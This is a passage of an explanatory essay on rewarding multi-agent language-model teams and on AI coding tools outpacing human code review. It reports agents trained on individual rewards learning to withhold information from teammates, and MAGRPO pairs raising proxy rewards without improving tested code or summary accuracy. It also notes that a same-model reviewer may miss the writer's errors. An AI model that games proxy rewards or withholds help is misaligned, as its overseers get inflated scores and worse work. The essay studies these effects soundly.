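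The 66% figure is exact if each step's rate is measured on the items that step receives. But engineers may test each agent separately on the same set of items, and then 66% finish only if failures at different steps are independent. The share that finishes is 90% if the same 10 items in 100 fail at every step, and 60% if each step fails on a different 10.

Agents often fail on the same items because some items are harder than others. Suppose 80 of 100 items pass every step, and each of the other 20 has a 50% chance of passing each step. Every agent would score about 90% if tested separately on all 100 items, but about 81 items would get through all the steps, because the early steps remove most of the hard ones.

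Failures can also cause one another. A writing agent that passes 90% of items when it works from sound plans may do worse with the planner's actual plans. A reviewing agent built on the same model as the writer may overlook the writer's mistakes. More items then pass all four steps, but some don't work, so the designer needs to check finished items independently of the reviewer.

### Rewarding a team for one success

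Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, trained teams of identical language models without assigned roles. Each agent works on its own copy of the task and decides when to send messages and when to read them. All agents on a team receive the same reward:

R = S × [1 − λ × min(1, tokens used by the team / (N × L))]

S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model writes, N is the number of agents, L is each agent's token limit, and λ is 0.25. A successful team earns 0.875 if it uses half its tokens and 0.75 if it uses them all. A failing team earns 0 however many tokens it uses. If the token penalty also applied to failures, a failing team could raise its reward by giving up early.

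The formula uses the team's best result because the task needs only one correct answer. If it used the sum, a team whose four agents all solved the same problem would earn four times as much as a team with one solver, and larger teams would earn more just for being larger. An average would reward each agent for its own correct answer. Jha and colleagues argue that this encourages agents to solve the problem separately and then debate towards a consensus.

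The shared reward was tested on two tasks. In the first, each of four agents receives one private number, and at least one agent must submit the complete sorted list. Teams succeeded 93% of the time with the shared reward, but only 13% of the time when each agent was rewarded only for its own correct list. Sending a number helps only the sender's teammates, so the individually rewarded agents learned to wait for the others' numbers, and many eventually stopped sending their own.

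In the second task, agents search a branching set of rooms for an exit, and any agent can find it alone. Individual rewards worked about as well as the shared reward here, because reports from teammates help an agent reach the exit itself. Without messages, the success rate of teams with the shared reward was 19 percentage points lower.

This comparison isolates the effect of the reward fairly well, since agents could send messages and had the same training budget under both rewards. Jha and colleagues trained only one team per condition, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 80 percentage points.

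The experiment does not test the argument against summing or averaging the agents' results. If every agent received the average of all four results, an agent that shared a number would still raise its own reward by helping its teammates answer. So the results are evidence against purely local rewards but not against group rewards.

As in the four-step chain, the probabilities of success multiply, so errors become more likely as teams grow. Suppose an agent correctly receives and records each teammate's number 90% of the time, independently. In a team of four, it gets all three teammates' numbers 73% of the time, but in a team of 16, it gets all 15 only 21% of the time. The trained teams kept their advantage with up to 12 agents, but every method performed poorly with 16.

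### Shared rewards and role rewards

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) also used a shared reward in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, MAGRPO, trains pairs of language models to write text or code together. In the coding task, one agent writes a helper function and the other writes the main function. The pair earns points for correct structure, valid syntax and passed tests, plus a bonus if the main function properly uses the helper. The pair must meet the requirements at each level before earning points at the next.

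The table gives results on problems that Liu and colleagues selected or wrote because two agents can usefully divide them. Each pair has two models of 3 billion parameters each, and the single model has 7 billion parameters.

| Agents | Tokens per second | Seconds per response | Tests passed | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, untrained | 65.5 | 1.4 | 63.4% | – |
| Single model, trained | 60.6 | 1.4 | 66.7% | – |
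| Pair, untrained | 189.4 | 1.1 | 40.1% | 54.3% |
| Pair, trained with MAGRPO | 192.4 | 1.5 | 71.2% | 86.0% |
| Pair, trained with MAGRPO and given feedback | 97.1 | 2.5 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

The trained pair without feedback produced almost three times as many tokens per second as the single models but took slightly longer to respond. Tokens per second measures activity, as does the number of brackets each stage handles.

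On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, training without feedback raised the pair's reward from 53.9% to 83.7% of the maximum. But the trained pair passed only 61.6% of tests, fewer than the untrained single model, which passed 64.8%. Part of the reward came from using the helper function, which does not matter to a user who only wants a working program.

The reward for writing measured even less of the final product. It depended on the length of the two texts, the overlap in their vocabulary and the number of transition words. On a summarising task, the trained pair earned 94.5% of the maximum reward and a larger single model earned 36.7%. The reward didn't measure whether a summary was accurate, and the single model hadn't been trained on it.

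Liu and colleagues did not compare their shared reward with individual rewards for the same pair, so their results don't show whether sharing caused the gains. *MAS-OPD*, which proposes a rival method, reran MAGRPO on six coding and mathematics benchmarks. With models of 1.7 billion parameters, trained teams beat untrained ones on only three of the six. With 4 billion parameters, the trained teams did better on all six, but by less than three percentage points on five. *MAS-OPD* points to credit assignment as a weakness of team rewards.

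*Stronger-MAS* (2025) adds a local reward for each agent's subtask to the team reward, with an adjustable weight. It cites the packet-routing study by Mao, Gong and Xiao as one inspiration. It also compares an agent's response only with other responses by the same role at the same turn, because instructions differ by role and turn.

Role rewards have the same problems as weighted mixtures, and designers must also specify each job correctly. Suppose a testing agent receives 80 working programs and 20 faulty ones. If its local reward is one point per program passed, it earns 100 points by passing everything and 80 by rejecting the faulty ones. Either way, 80 working programs reach users, so if the team reward counts only those, any positive weight on the local reward favours passing everything. *MAS-OPD* adds that designers must rewrite local rewards whenever the task, the roles or the rules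 of interaction change.

### Recording how agents cooperate

A final score does not show how a team reached its result. Yang, Nourzad and colleagues (2026), in *COOP²*, point out that a team can succeed through individual effort without meaningful cooperation, or fail even though its members cooperated well on part of the task.

Their framework records agents' plans, messages and interruptions and links them to the actions that follow and to progress on each task. The record also shows when an agent is reasoning, waiting for others, carrying out its plan or responding to an interruption. It tracks four kinds of requirement for cooperation:

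- *Timing*: agents may have to act at the same moment.
- *Position*: agents may have to be in particular places at the same time.
- *Participation*: the group needs enough agents with the right abilities.
- *Dependencies*: agents may need access to certain tools before they can finish.

Suppose four agents have to lift a crate together. In one run, only three agents come. In another, all four come but one lifts too late. Both runs score zero, but better recruitment would fix the first and a signal to start lifting would fix the second.

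Before agents act, a related method called COOP²-Repair estimates how likely their current plans are to meet each of these requirements. If an estimate falls below a threshold, the method opens a message channel in which the agents can revise their plans and call in others. Yang and colleagues report that this improved task success in two simulated environments but required more decisions and messages. Time spent planning and talking counts towards each run's time limit in these environments, so the extra communication leaves less time to act.

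### From written code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied whether AI tools that speed up coding also lead to more finished software. Using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, they matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer developers were using such tools undetected. They compared how the two developers' output changed.

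Developers save sets of changes as *commits*, use *pull requests* to ask others to review changes and add them to a project, and package versions of the software as *releases*. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work on their own.

| Measure | Output as a multiple of the level without AI tools |
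|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, therefore rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor of A and human work stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

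[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the share of a small increase in the previous stage's output that carries over to the next stage. The parameter σ measures how easily extra output from the previous stage can replace human work. At σ = 0, extra output can't replace any human work, as on the bracket line, where more prepared brackets don't make up for a lack of painting.

The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. For example, if θ is 0.5, multiplying the number of commits by 2.8 raises the next stage's output by 24%, and even an unlimited number of commits would raise it by only 26%.

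This estimate does not independently show that human review causes the gap. Demirer and colleagues obtained it by fitting the model to the shrinking gains, and none of their six output measures records how long code waits for review. They describe the pattern as consistent with human bottlenecks, which is a fair reading, but other explanations are possible:

- Each release may contain more work than before. Developers who publish a new version every month can add more features without publishing more often.
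- The measures cover different groups of developers. The estimates for releases include only those who had published one shortly before adopting the tool. For OpenAI's coding agent Codex, that was about 3,000 developers, compared with 41,000 for commits. The gains in commits were larger for less active developers, so a more active group could show smaller gains even without a bottleneck.
- Some of the extra code may not be worth releasing. The study has no direct measure of quality.

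Smaller commits are a less likely explanation, because lines of code grew much faster than commits. But AI tools may also use more lines for the same job.

Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. A larger share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The researchers can't tell whether these apps were poor or hard to find. If they were hard to find, the bottleneck would come after release, and faster code review would not remove it.

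### Code review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined review more closely, following 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is merged when its changes become part of the main code. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

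AI use probably explains only part of the rise in developers' output. One study compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Its main estimate is that AI use at April 2026 levels raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them, so the exact effect is uncertain.

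The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with 10 lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points, so developers probably did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The target left out the cost of the tools and the quality of review. Spending on one AI tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The s³ reward, by contrast, subtracts a penalty for the tokens a team uses.

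Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with written comments from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Combining the human review figures with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of where the extra work went:

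| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with written human comments | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a human without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Of the 210 additional pull requests, only 26 received written comments from a human reviewer. A count of merged pull requests weights all three kinds equally.

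### Whether review limits output

He and colleagues describe human review as the bottleneck. Their data show that reviewers were under pressure, with each handling about twice as many pull requests as before. After adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others by the same developer in the same month. They did not go through more rounds of revision, so extra rework is unlikely to be the cause. However, the labelled changes may have been more complex, and so would have taken longer to review anyway.

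A bottleneck on a production line limits output, but at this company merging almost kept pace with writing code. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, so merged pull requests grew by a factor of about 2.9 while the total grew by a factor of 3.1. The company avoided the limit by letting more code through without human review, and late in the study it began approving some pull requests automatically.

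The study therefore provides clearer evidence of a shortage of human review than of a limit on merged code. A direct test would add reviewers to randomly chosen teams, leave their coding tools unchanged and measure whether those teams released more working software. Neither software study did this. He and colleagues also measured merged code rather than releases, so their figure of 2.09 is not comparable with the 30% rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues found.

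Less careful review could also let more faults through, but He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. However, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The data do not show whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones introduced with AI.

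Some losses may also take longer to appear. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) cites earlier research in which projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, gained speed in the short term but accumulated more technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder). If developers later have to rewrite merged code, the original work becomes a downstream loss but still counts towards the company's target.
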